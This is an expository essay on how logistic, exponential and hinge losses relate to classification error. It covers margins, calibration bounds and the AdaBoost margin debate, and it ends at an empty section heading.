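# Logistic, hinge and exponential losses, and how they overfit in overparameterised neural networks

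## The three losses, classification error and the margin

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers in machine learning compute a real number f(x) from an input x, then predict class +1 if f(x) is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The model may be a linear rule, which takes a weighted sum of the features of x, or a neural network, which stacks many layers of such sums with a simple nonlinear function between them. Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of labelled examples.

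People judge a classifier mainly by how often it is wrong. The zero-one loss equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average over a set of examples is the error rate, or error. Training nearly always minimises a surrogate loss instead, a function of the classifier's output that is easier to minimise. In *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues (2025) treat as basic to the field the distinction between the loss, which developers use to set the weights, and the metric, such as accuracy, which they use to evaluate the finished model. Three surrogates recur in the theory. The logistic loss comes from statistical models of probability, the exponential loss underlies the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, and the hinge loss underlies the support vector machine, a linear classifier that dominated much of the field before deep learning.

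Minimising a surrogate loss instead of the classification error is harmless as long as the two move together. In large neural networks they often do not, and the surrogate loss on new examples can rise for much of training while the error on the same examples stays flat or even falls.

### The margin, and why the error itself is no use to gradient descent

The true label y is either +1 or −1. The margin of an example is m = y f(x), the label times the output. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its absolute value is the output's distance from zero. For example, an output of −3 gives a margin of 3 if the label is −1 and a margin of −3 if the label is +1.

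The zero-one loss is a step function of the margin, equal to 1 when the margin is negative and 0 when it is positive. This makes it unsuitable for gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change in the weights shifts each margin only slightly, and the number of errors stays the same unless a margin crosses zero. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction in which to move. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that minimising the zero-one loss on a training set is NP-hard even for linear rules, so no efficient general method is known for any other algorithm to use.

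Doubling every weight of a linear rule doubles every margin but changes no predictions. Theorists therefore compare classifiers by the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by a measure of the size of the weights, so that rescaling the weights does not change it. For a linear rule, dividing by the length of the weight vector gives the example's distance from the boundary between the classes, with a negative sign if the example is on the wrong side. The surrogate losses depend on the raw margin instead, which causes much of their odd behaviour in large networks.

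### Values and slopes

The three losses are:

- logistic: log(1 + e^(−m))
- exponential: e^(−m)
- hinge: max(0, 1 − m)

The logarithm here is natural. *Supervised Classification* (2017) and some other works use base 2, which multiplies the logistic loss by about 1.44. The loss then equals 1 at m = 0 and is never below the zero-one loss, which is already true of the exponential and hinge losses. The choice of base does not affect which weights minimise the loss.

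| Margin m | Zero-one loss | Logistic loss (slope) | Exponential loss (slope) | Hinge loss (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 (−0.88) | 7.39 (−7.39) | 3 (−1) |
| 0 | jumps from 1 to 0 | 0.69 (−0.50) | 1 (−1) | 1 (−1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 (−0.27) | 0.37 (−0.37) | 0 (corner: −1 on the left, 0 on the right) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 (−0.047) | 0.050 (−0.050) | 0 (0) |

The slope of a loss matters as much as its value, because it sets the weight of each example in a training step. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one example equals the slope at that example's margin, times y, times the gradient of f(x).

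The exponential loss penalises badly misclassified examples far more than the other two losses do. At a margin of −10, the logistic loss is about 10, the hinge loss is 11 and the exponential loss is about 22,026. The slope of the exponential loss has the same magnitude as the loss itself, so one badly misclassified example, perhaps one with a wrong label, can outweigh thousands of borderline ones. The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than −1, so the same example counts at most twice as much as one exactly on the boundary.

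On correctly classified examples, the hinge loss falls to zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. Its slope is also zero beyond that point, so examples with larger margins no longer affect training. The logistic and exponential losses shrink roughly like e^(−m), a property called an exponential tail, and are nearly equal by m = 3. Neither reaches zero, so every example still contributes a small gradient towards a larger margin, however large its margin already is.

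The hinge loss has a corner at m = 1, where its slope is undefined. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a drawback that makes the loss hard to optimise. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* treats it as a technicality and sets the slope to zero at the corner.

When a network chooses among more than two classes, as most real networks do, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to K classes. The network produces one output z_k per class. The softmax function converts these outputs to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)). The loss is −log p_y, where y is now the index of the correct class. With two classes this reduces to log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's output minus the other one. With more classes, the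 natural margin m is the correct class's output minus the largest of the others, and the cross-entropy always lies between log(1 + e^(−m)) and log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)). The loss therefore still decays exponentially as m grows, and no finite outputs bring it to zero.

### Multiplying every output by the same number

A small calculation shows how a surrogate loss can rise while the error stands still. Take ten test points. The classifier gets nine right, each with margin +1, and one wrong, with margin −1. Now multiply every output by a positive number c. No sign changes, so the error is 10% whatever the value of c. The mean losses behave quite differently:

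| Multiplier c | Error | Mean logistic loss | Mean exponential loss | Mean hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 10% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.51 | 14.8 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.00 | 2,203 | 1.10 |

For the logistic loss the mean is log(1 + e^(−c)) + c/10. As c grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, while the second, which comes entirely from the one wrong point, grows without limit. The sum is smallest at c = log 9, about 2.2. The logistic model turns an output f into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so at c = 2.2 the classifier's confidence in each prediction is 90%, which equals its accuracy. At c = 5 its confidence is 99.3%, but its accuracy is still 90%.

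The exponential loss has its minimum earlier, at c = log 3 or about 1.1, and then grows exponentially, again because of a single point. The hinge loss is lowest at c = 1 and then rises by 0.1 for each unit of c, the same rate at which the logistic loss eventually rises. So on test data with some errors, large outputs increase the hinge loss about as much as the logistic loss, and any advantage of the hinge loss has to come from training that leaves the outputs smaller.

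The same pattern holds for any finite set of labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if at least one example is misclassified, exactly one positive multiplier minimises the cross-entropy. If the classifier gets every example right, the loss keeps falling as the multiplier grows, so no multiplier minimises it.

Loss and error diverge in the same way in real networks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small colour pictures in 100 classes. When they cut the size of the training steps tenfold after 250 passes through the data, cross-entropy and error on the test set both dropped immediately. Cross-entropy then rose over the rest of training, while error fell from 29% to 27%. Rescaling the outputs cannot explain the fall in error, because it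 changes no predictions, so the boundary between the classes must have moved as well. Scale does seem to account for most of the overconfidence. Multiplying all the network's outputs by a single number, fitted on held-out data, reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 12.67% to 0.96%.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports the average test cross-entropy separately for the examples that a network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. Late in training, the average over the correct examples kept falling, and the whole rise in test cross-entropy came from the misclassified ones, just as the tenth point does all the harm in the calculation above.

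It therefore matters whether training keeps enlarging the outputs, which depends on the loss and on whether the model can fit its training data completely.

### When the model can fit everything

Training data are separable for a given model if some setting of its weights classifies every example correctly. For a linear classifier, this means that a flat boundary can separate all the positive examples from all the negative ones. A model is overparameterised if it has enough capacity to fit every training example.

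Mattei and Loureiro's result applies to a training set as well as to held-out data, and there it marks a sharp change. While a model still gets some training example wrong, its training cross-entropy has a best finite scale, and outputs beyond that scale make the loss worse. Once the model gets every training example right, enlarging the outputs always pays. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what follows for linear rules under the logistic loss and others like it: with small enough steps, gradient descent on separable data drives the loss to zero, and the weights and every training margin grow without bound. (The direction in which the weights grow turns out to be that of the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest training margin is largest among classifiers with weights of a fixed size.)

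Neural networks can easily achieve the same result by scaling up their weights. ReLU units pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so in a ReLU network without constant offsets, doubling the weights in all L layers multiplies every output by 2^L without changing any prediction. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that after training accuracy reached 100%, the updates mostly scaled up the outputs without moving the decision boundary. The paper covers tasks where test accuracy improves only long after training accuracy has peaked.

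Scaling up any linear rule that separates the data eventually brings its smallest training margin to 1. Under the hinge loss, the training loss and its slope are then exactly zero, so the weights stop moving. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018) notes that hinge-loss training of overparameterised networks therefore stops by itself, whereas with cross-entropy somebody has to choose when to end it. Once the hinge loss reaches zero, training no longer enlarges the outputs, but this does not limit how large they may be on new examples.

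The fitting threshold is the model size at which training first fits every example. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) call it the interpolation threshold in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Physicists call it a jamming transition, after the point at which loose grains lock into a solid. Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb for neural networks is one parameter per training example per class. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes and found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units for their images. By the same rule, ImageNet, with about a million pictures in a thousand classes, might need a billion parameters. The threshold also depends on how long training runs, since a network that fails to fit its data in a short run may succeed in a longer one.

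In the experiments of *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size they needed for zero training error, even when 5% of the training labels were random. These results conflict with an older view that a model past that size has memorised its data and will predict badly. Whether such networks overfit depends on whether we measure test loss, which is the average surrogate loss on unseen examples, or test error, which is the share of those examples that the classifier gets wrong. A network can overfit badly in test loss without overfitting at all in test error.

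The scaling argument shows that this can happen, but not when. It assumes that the predictions are fixed, while real training also moves the boundary, which can improve or worsen the predictions, and the three losses weight the examples differently as it moves. So we need experiments as well as mathematics to find out what happens to test loss and test error when a network that can fit all of its training data is trained with the logistic, exponential or hinge loss, and how much of the difference margins explain.

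## What a low surrogate loss guarantees about accuracy

A low logistic, exponential or hinge loss forces the classification error to be low, in a precise sense. The converse is false, since rescaling a classifier's outputs can give it a high surrogate loss even when it makes few errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) proved the general theorem in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, simplifying and extending bounds that Zhang (2004) had derived for particular losses in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*.

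Both works concern expected loss on new data, which the test loss estimates. A trained classifier can have a higher error than the best possible classifier because its training set is finite, because its model cannot express the best rule, or because training minimised a surrogate loss. Bartlett and colleagues isolate the effect of the surrogate by assuming unlimited data and a classifier that can be any function.

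### The best output at a single input

Let p be the probability that the label is +1 at a given input. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, for example when people disagree about whether a message is spam. The best classifier predicts the likelier class and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). A classifier's excess error is its probability of error minus this minimum, averaged over inputs. Its excess surrogate risk is its expected surrogate loss minus the lowest expected loss that any function achieves.

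Let φ(m) denote the surrogate loss at margin m. If the classifier can be any function, it can choose its output a separately at each input. The best choice minimises the expected loss at that input, p φ(a) + (1 − p) φ(−a), where p is the probability that the input's label is +1.

For the logistic loss, the derivative of this expression is 1/(1 + e^(−a)) − p, which is zero at a = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the positive class. For the exponential loss, the derivative is (1 − p)e^a − p e^(−a), which is zero when e^(2a) = p/(1 − p), so the best output is half the log-odds. For the hinge loss, the expression equals 1 − (2p − 1)a between a = −1 and a = 1. This is a straight line, so the best output is at an endpoint, +1 if p is above ½ and −1 if it is below. Going past ±1 adds loss unless the label is certain.

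| Probability p of label +1 | Best logistic output | Best exponential output | Best hinge output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | anything from 1 up |

The multipliers in the row for 0.9 are those that minimised the three losses on ten test points with one error, because the prediction was also right nine times in ten there.

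The logistic and exponential outputs increase steadily with p, so we can recover p from the output a. It is 1/(1 + e^(−a)) for the logistic loss and 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) for the exponential loss. The hinge output is the same at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.99, so it shows only which class is more likely. Zhang considers this a serious drawback of support vector machines. With several classes, for example, it is not safe to train a separate machine for each class and pick the class whose machine gives the largest output, because all the machines should output −1 at an input where every class has probability below one half.

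The last row shows a drawback of the logistic and exponential losses, which is that the best output is infinite when the label is certain. Zhang finds the problem milder for the logistic loss, because its sensitivity to a wrong probability grows only linearly with the size of the output, while the exponential loss's sensitivity grows exponentially.

### Classification calibration

In every row of the table except the first, the best output has the sign of the more likely class. Bartlett and colleagues formalise this by calling a loss classification-calibrated if, at every p other than ½, restricting the output to zero or the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest expected loss. They prove that this condition on single inputs holds if and only if, for every distribution of the data, any sequence of functions that drives the expected surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error to its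 minimum.

A convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at margin zero and its derivative there is negative. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all meet this condition. The hinge loss has a corner, but it is at margin 1, so the loss is still differentiable at zero.

A convex loss with a corner at zero margin can be minimised without producing an accurate classifier, even if the loss always decreases. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for negative margins m and e^(−m) for positive ones. When the probability of the positive class is between one third and two thirds, the output that minimises the expected loss is exactly 0, which favours neither class.

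### From excess loss to excess error

The main theorem turns this into numbers: ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk, where ψ is a function that depends on the loss.

To see where ψ comes from, suppose a classifier predicts the less likely class at some input. This adds t = |2p − 1| to the error there. Under a convex calibrated loss, any output that makes this mistake has an expected loss of at least φ(0), which is approached as the output nears 0. The best output has a lower expected loss, H(p). The mistake therefore adds at least φ(0) − H(p) to the surrogate loss, and ψ(t) is this difference at p = (1 + t)/2. Because ψ is convex, the inequality still holds after averaging over inputs.

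| Loss | Lowest expected loss H(p) | ψ(t) | Excess error possible at excess risk 0.1 | At 0.01 | At 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2 min(p, 1 − p) | t | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential | 2√(p(1 − p)) | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Logistic | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | ½[(1 + t) log(1 + t) + (1 − t) log(1 − t)] | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

For the exponential loss, an excess risk of 0.01 means √(1 − t²) = 0.99, so t² = 0.0199 and t = 0.141. The logistic loss gives almost the same t, because both functions are close to t²/2 when t is small. The excess error under these two losses can thus be about the square root of twice the excess risk, while under the hinge loss it is never more than the excess risk.

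No better bound of this form exists, because for every t Bartlett and colleagues construct data and a classifier that come arbitrarily close to equality. In the logistic case, suppose the label is +1 with probability 0.57 for every input, and the classifier always outputs a negative number very close to zero. The classifier is wrong 57% of the time, while the lowest possible error rate is 43%, yet its expected loss is only 0.01 above the minimum.

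That example needs very ambiguous labels. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, shows that the square root disappears when p stays a fixed distance from ½. If every label has at most a 10% chance of differing from the likelier class, her bound on the excess error is 2.7 times the excess logistic risk, so an excess risk of 0.01 allows an excess error of at most 0.027. If the best possible error is zero, the factor falls to 1/log 2, or 1.44. Carefully labelled images of handwritten digits are much closer to these cases than to the 57% coin.

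### Does a smooth loss have to pay the square root?

The hinge loss has a linear bound because it is a straight line near margin zero. When p is slightly above ½, its best output is already 1, and moving there from 0 lowers the expected loss by t. The logistic loss is curved at zero, so its best output is only about 2t, and moving there from 0 lowers the expected loss by about t²/2.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, proved that the square-root rate is exact for every convex margin loss that is twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero. They extended the result to cross-entropy and other common multi-class losses. This seemed to make a trade-off unavoidable, because smooth losses are easier to optimise but lack the hinge loss's linear bound. After T steps, the standard guarantee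 for gradient methods leaves an optimisation error of order 1/T on a smooth convex loss, but 1/√T on a convex loss with corners. The hinge loss's linear bound therefore does not imply that training with it gives fewer errors.

Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, showed that a convex loss can be smooth and still have a linear regret bound. They construct such a loss for any task with finitely many possible predictions by building the task's lowest achievable error into the entropy function that generates the loss. Their construction needs its own rule for converting outputs to predictions.

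Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give explicit formulas that keep the usual rule of predicting the class with the largest output. Their logistic version is:

- 2 log(1 + e^(−1−m)) + 2 for m below −1
- 1 − m + 2 log 2 for m from −1 to 1
- 2 log(1 + e^(1−m)) for m above 1

The pieces join with matching values and slopes, and the straight middle has no curvature at zero, so the theorem of Mao and colleagues does not apply to this loss. Mohri and Zhong calculated the excess error and excess risk exactly for coins with bias between 0.0001 and 0.1, and found that the two were proportional under the new loss. When they shrank the straight segment to a half-width of 0.00001, the excess error again scaled with the square root of the excess risk.

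The change makes less difference than it may seem to for networks that fit their training data. The new loss still has an exponential tail above margin 1, so on separable data it keeps falling as the outputs grow. A small excess risk now gives a tighter bound on excess error, but this helps only if the trained network has a small excess risk on new data.

### When the classifier cannot be any function

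Calibration can fail badly as a guide when the model is too limited to express the best rule. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show this with four groups of points on a line. Take these proportions:

- 45% of the points at x = 0.01, with label +1
- 45% at x = −0.01, with label −1
- 5% at x = −1, with label +1
- 5% at x = 1, with label −1

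A linear rule that predicts +1 to the right of zero misclassifies only the distant 10% of points. But it needs a weight of 100 to give the 90% near zero a margin of 1, and that weight gives the distant points margins of −100. Minimising the hinge loss over linear rules gives a weight of −1, with a mean loss of 0.91 and an error of 90%. The logistic and exponential losses also choose a negative weight. As the inner points move closer to zero and the outer groups shrink, the error of the linear rule that minimises any convex calibrated loss approaches 100%, even though a linear rule with low error still exists.

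Zhang gives an example with two candidate models of a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time. One model gives heads probability 1 and the other 0.1. The first predicts far more accurately, but its logistic loss becomes infinite at the first tail, so with enough tosses, minimising the logistic loss selects the second model, which is wrong 99.9% of the time.

The three losses are not equally prone to such failures. Ben-David and colleagues consider inputs of length at most 1 and suppose that some linear rule, with weights of length at most B, achieves a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of examples. Minimising the hinge loss then guarantees an error below (B + 1)ν, and no convex loss can improve on this bound by more than about a factor of two. With B = 9 and ν = 0.1%, the hinge guarantee is 1%, while minimising the exponential loss gives an error of at least 12.5% on some data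 sets. The lower bound for the logistic loss grows roughly linearly with B, as it does for the hinge.

Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong developed H-consistency bounds to deal with limited models. H stands for the set of functions that the model can express, such as all networks of a given size with bounded weights. The bounds compare a classifier with the best member of H instead of the best function of any kind. In the form that Mao and colleagues give:

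(error − lowest error in H) + M₀₁ ≤ Γ((expected surrogate loss − lowest in H) + M_φ)

Here Γ is an increasing function that takes the place of the inverse of ψ. The two terms M are minimisability gaps, one for the zero-one loss and one for the surrogate. Each gap is the lowest expected loss in H minus the average loss from choosing the best member of H separately for each input. Both gaps are zero when H contains all functions.

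In the example with four groups of points, a different linear rule for each group would bring both losses to zero, so M₀₁ is 0.10 and M_φ for the hinge loss is 0.91. For the rule that minimises the hinge loss, the inequality therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.91, and the actual error is 0.90. The bound is nearly exact, and it is high because of the surrogate's gap, which more training cannot reduce.

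Limits on the outputs also change Γ. If a network can only output values between −½ and ½, the best output reduces the expected hinge loss by t/2 instead of t, so the same excess risk allows twice the excess error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) derives explicit bounds of this kind for linear models and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The linear bound of Mohri and Zhong, by contrast, assumes that H can produce every real number at every input, which a network with bounded weights cannot do.

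Cao and colleagues justify working with all functions by arguing that overparameterised models are expressive enough for the difference not to matter. This is reasonable with regard to expressiveness, since a large network can easily classify the four groups, but the finite training set remains the main obstacle.

### After the network has fitted its training set

In the theorem, p is the true probability of a label. A training set usually contains each input only once, with one label, so the observed share of positive labels at that input is 0 or 1. A network flexible enough to fit every label can lower its training loss by treating them all as certain, including the wrong ones. The best function on unlimited data recovers the true probabilities, but a network fitted to a finite training set may not.

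A tiny training loss proves that the network has fitted its training set, because every wrong prediction has a logistic loss of at least log 2, about 0.69. The theorem applies to accuracy on new data only if the expected loss on new data is close to its minimum, and fitting the training set does not ensure that.

Suppose that a classifier always predicts the likelier class, that this class is right with probability 0.9 at every input, and that all outputs have size c. Its excess error is zero at every c. The table gives the largest excess error that the theorem permits, given the expected loss:

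| Output size c | Actual excess error | Permitted under logistic | Permitted under exponential | Permitted under hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 |

At c = 10, the theorem allows almost any error under all three losses, even though the classifier is as accurate as possible. The inequality still holds, but it limits the error only when the excess risk is small, and for some linear models that fit noisy data, the expected logistic loss provably diverges.

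For the logistic loss, Zhang's analysis shows that the excess risk equals the average relative entropy, a standard measure of mismatch, between the true probabilities and those the outputs imply. If the true probability is 0.9 and the outputs imply 0.99995, the mismatch is large, but the prediction is the same because both probabilities are above one half.

Rescaling the classifier can recover part of the lost information. It leaves the error unchanged, so the tightest bound the theorem gives for any rescaled copy also holds for the original. In the table, rescaling to c = log 9 brings the logistic bound down to zero. On real data, however, the lowest achievable expected loss is unknown, and so is the excess risk. A cruder bound can still be computed, because the test error is at most the test cross-entropy divided by log 2. If the test cross-entropy is above log 2 ≈ 0.69, this bound exceeds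 1 and doesn't limit the test error.

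## AdaBoost: the exponential loss and the first margin explanation

In the mid-1990s, several researchers noticed that classifiers built by boosting kept improving on new data after they had fitted every training example. Boosting combines many crude classifiers into an accurate one by a weighted vote. The best-known boosting algorithm, AdaBoost, minimises the exponential loss. Attempts to explain its test error led to a theory based on margins and to a long dispute over whether margins were the right explanation.

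### One round of AdaBoost

AdaBoost needs a base learner, a method that can find a classifier somewhat better than chance for any weighting of the training examples. These base classifiers output +1 or −1 and are often small decision trees, which classify an input by a short sequence of tests. A tree with only one test is called a decision stump.

All n training examples start with weight 1/n. Each round t then has three steps, given here as in Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*:

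1. The base learner finds a classifier h_t for the weighted examples. Its weighted error ε_t is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
2. AdaBoost gives h_t a voting weight α_t = ½ log((1 − ε_t)/ε_t), which is larger the smaller the error.
3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example that h_t got wrong by e^(α_t) and the weight of every other example by e^(−α_t), then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

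The final classifier predicts the sign of F(x) = α_1 h_1(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

Suppose the first classifier gets three of ten examples wrong, so ε is 0.3 and α is 0.42. After the update, each of the three has weight 1/6 and each of the other seven has weight 1/14, so the three errors carry half the total weight. In every round, the update gives the latest classifier's errors half the total weight. Under the new weights that classifier is no better than random guessing, so the base learner has to find a different one.

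### Why this is descent on the exponential loss

The exponential loss of example i under the current vote is w_i = e^(−y_i F(x_i)). Adding α_t h_t to the vote multiplies w_i by e^(−α_t y_i h_t(x_i)), which is the factor in step 3. So an example's weight in AdaBoost is always proportional to its exponential loss.

The other two steps follow from coordinate descent, a method that changes one parameter at a time. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, describe AdaBoost in this way, with one coordinate for the voting weight of each possible base classifier. Let W be the total loss. Adding α times a classifier with weighted error ε changes the total to

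W [(1 − ε)e^(−α) + ε e^α].

The slope of the loss at α = 0 is −W(1 − 2ε), so the loss falls fastest for the classifier with the lowest weighted error. The loss along that coordinate reaches its minimum, 2W√(ε(1 − ε)), at α = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is AdaBoost's voting weight.

The mean exponential loss starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)). If no weighted error ε_t exceeds 0.4, every round cuts the loss by at least 2%, and after 339 rounds it is below 1/1000. With 1,000 training examples, a single misclassified example would add at least 1/1000 to the mean loss, so by then the training error must be zero. The loss is still positive, and AdaBoost can keep reducing it.

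Further rounds enlarge the total voting weight, so the raw margins can grow without limit. Boosting theory uses a normalised margin, y F(x) / (α_1 + … + α_T), which lies between −1 and 1. It equals the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the wrong one. The divisor is the L1 norm of the voting weights, the sum of their absolute values. Gradient descent on the logistic loss leads to a classifier that maximises the margin normalised by the L2 norm instead, which is the ordinary length of the weight vector.

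### Better on new letters after a perfect training score

In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on a 26-class letter recognition benchmark, using full decision trees as base classifiers. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. With five boosted trees, the training error was already zero and the test error was 8.4%. By round 1,000 the test error had fallen to 3.1%, even though the combined trees had more than two million nodes. Bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote, had a test error of 6.6% with 1,000 trees.

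An earlier bound by Freund and Schapire did not predict this. It limits the gap between test and training error to order √(Td/n), which grows with the number of rounds T. Here d is the VC-dimension of the base classifiers, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

While the training error stayed at zero, the margins changed a great deal. With 26 classes, the margin is the vote share of the correct letter minus the largest vote share of any wrong letter. At round 5, about 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and by round 100 none did. AdaBoost raised the small margins partly by reducing the large ones. Even its largest margins ended well below 1, whereas bagging left as many as half of the examples with a margin of 1.

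These curves show test error, but the exponential test loss of such a vote can be very large. If 1,000 classifiers vote on a two-class problem and each has a weighted error of 0.3, their voting weights sum to about 424. A single test example with a normalised margin of −0.1 then has a loss of e^42.4, or more than 10^18.

### A bound without the number of rounds

Schapire and Freund's team proposed that test error depends on how many training margins are small. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every weighted vote over a finite set H of base classifiers satisfies, for every θ above zero,

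test error ≤ (share of training margins at most θ) + O(√(log n · log|H| / (θ²n) + log(1/δ)/n)).

"Test error" here is the error rate on the whole population, and O hides a constant factor. For infinite sets of base classifiers, a similar bound holds with the VC-dimension in place of log|H|. Neither bound includes the number of rounds T.

The proof replaces the full vote with a small poll, which averages the outputs of N base classifiers drawn at random with probabilities proportional to their voting weights. If the full vote has a margin of 0.5 on some example, a poll of 200 classifiers has less than a 0.2% chance of giving a margin below 0.25. The poll therefore nearly always agrees with the full vote where margins are large, even if the full vote has a million classifiers. There are at most |H|^N possible polls, few enough for a standard counting argument to show that all of them perform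 about as well on new data as on the training set. The required poll size depends on θ and n but not on T.

Schapire and colleagues use the exponential loss to show that AdaBoost produces large margins. If A is the total voting weight, an example with normalised margin at most θ has an exponential loss of at least e^(−θA). The share of such examples is therefore at most e^(θA) times the mean exponential loss. If every weighted error is at most ½ − γ, this bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds for any θ below γ. Høgsgaard calculates that log(n)/γ² rounds are enough to bring the margins of all n training examples above γ/2. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this takes 691 rounds, about twice as many as it takes to guarantee zero training error.

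The bound is qualitatively right but far too loose to predict actual error rates. With a million possible base classifiers, 10,000 examples and every margin above 0.5, it allows a test error of about one third. "Boosting the Margin" (1998) acknowledges this and notes that a different criterion might predict performance better.

### Breiman's counterexample and the reply

*Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (Breiman, 1999) improved the bound to order log n · log|H| / (θ²n), without the square root, for the case where every training margin is at least θ. This bound suggests maximising the smallest margin, which AdaBoost does not always do.

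Breiman treated the problem as a game in which one player picks a training example, the other picks a weighted vote, and the payoff is the vote's margin on that example. Suppose that for every weighting of the examples some base classifier has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ. The minimax theorem then implies that some vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example. Breiman designed arc-gv to find the vote with the largest minimum margin. It runs AdaBoost but subtracts ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) from each voting weight, where ρ is the current vote's smallest training margin.

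Breiman compared AdaBoost with arc-gv using trees with a fixed number of leaves. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had higher margins across the whole distribution, but its test error was worse in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison on five data sets, with 500 rounds of boosting and ten random splits of each data set. They got the same result, but also measured the depth of the trees, the longest sequence of tests in each.

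| Data set | Test error: AdaBoost | Test error: arc-gv | Smallest margin: AdaBoost | Smallest margin: arc-gv | Mean depth: AdaBoost | Mean depth: arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
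| Splice | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's on every data set. Allowing deeper trees enlarges the set of possible trees, so Reyzin and Schapire argued that arc-gv achieved its larger margins by using a more complex set of base classifiers. Arc-gv's individual trees also overfitted slightly more. On the breast cancer data, their test error exceeded their training error by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for AdaBoost's trees.

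The reply is plausible, but it fits some rows better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv made nearly twice as many errors as AdaBoost with trees only 0.06 levels deeper. The 1998 bound as stated also doesn't support the reply, because both algorithms chose from the same set of 16-leaf trees and so have the same complexity term. AdaBoost's term is smaller only if shallow trees are counted as a separate, smaller set.

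To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire switched to decision stumps. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets, by at most 0.7 percentage points. Arc-gv had the larger smallest margin on three of them, but its average margins were far lower, at 0.05 to 0.14 compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost. These results agree with a theory based on the whole distribution of margins, but they do not settle the original objection, because arc-gv no longer had higher margins throughout. Reyzin and Schapire found no type of base classifier of fixed complexity that gave arc-gv higher margins throughout, and left open whether one exists.

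### How much margins can guarantee

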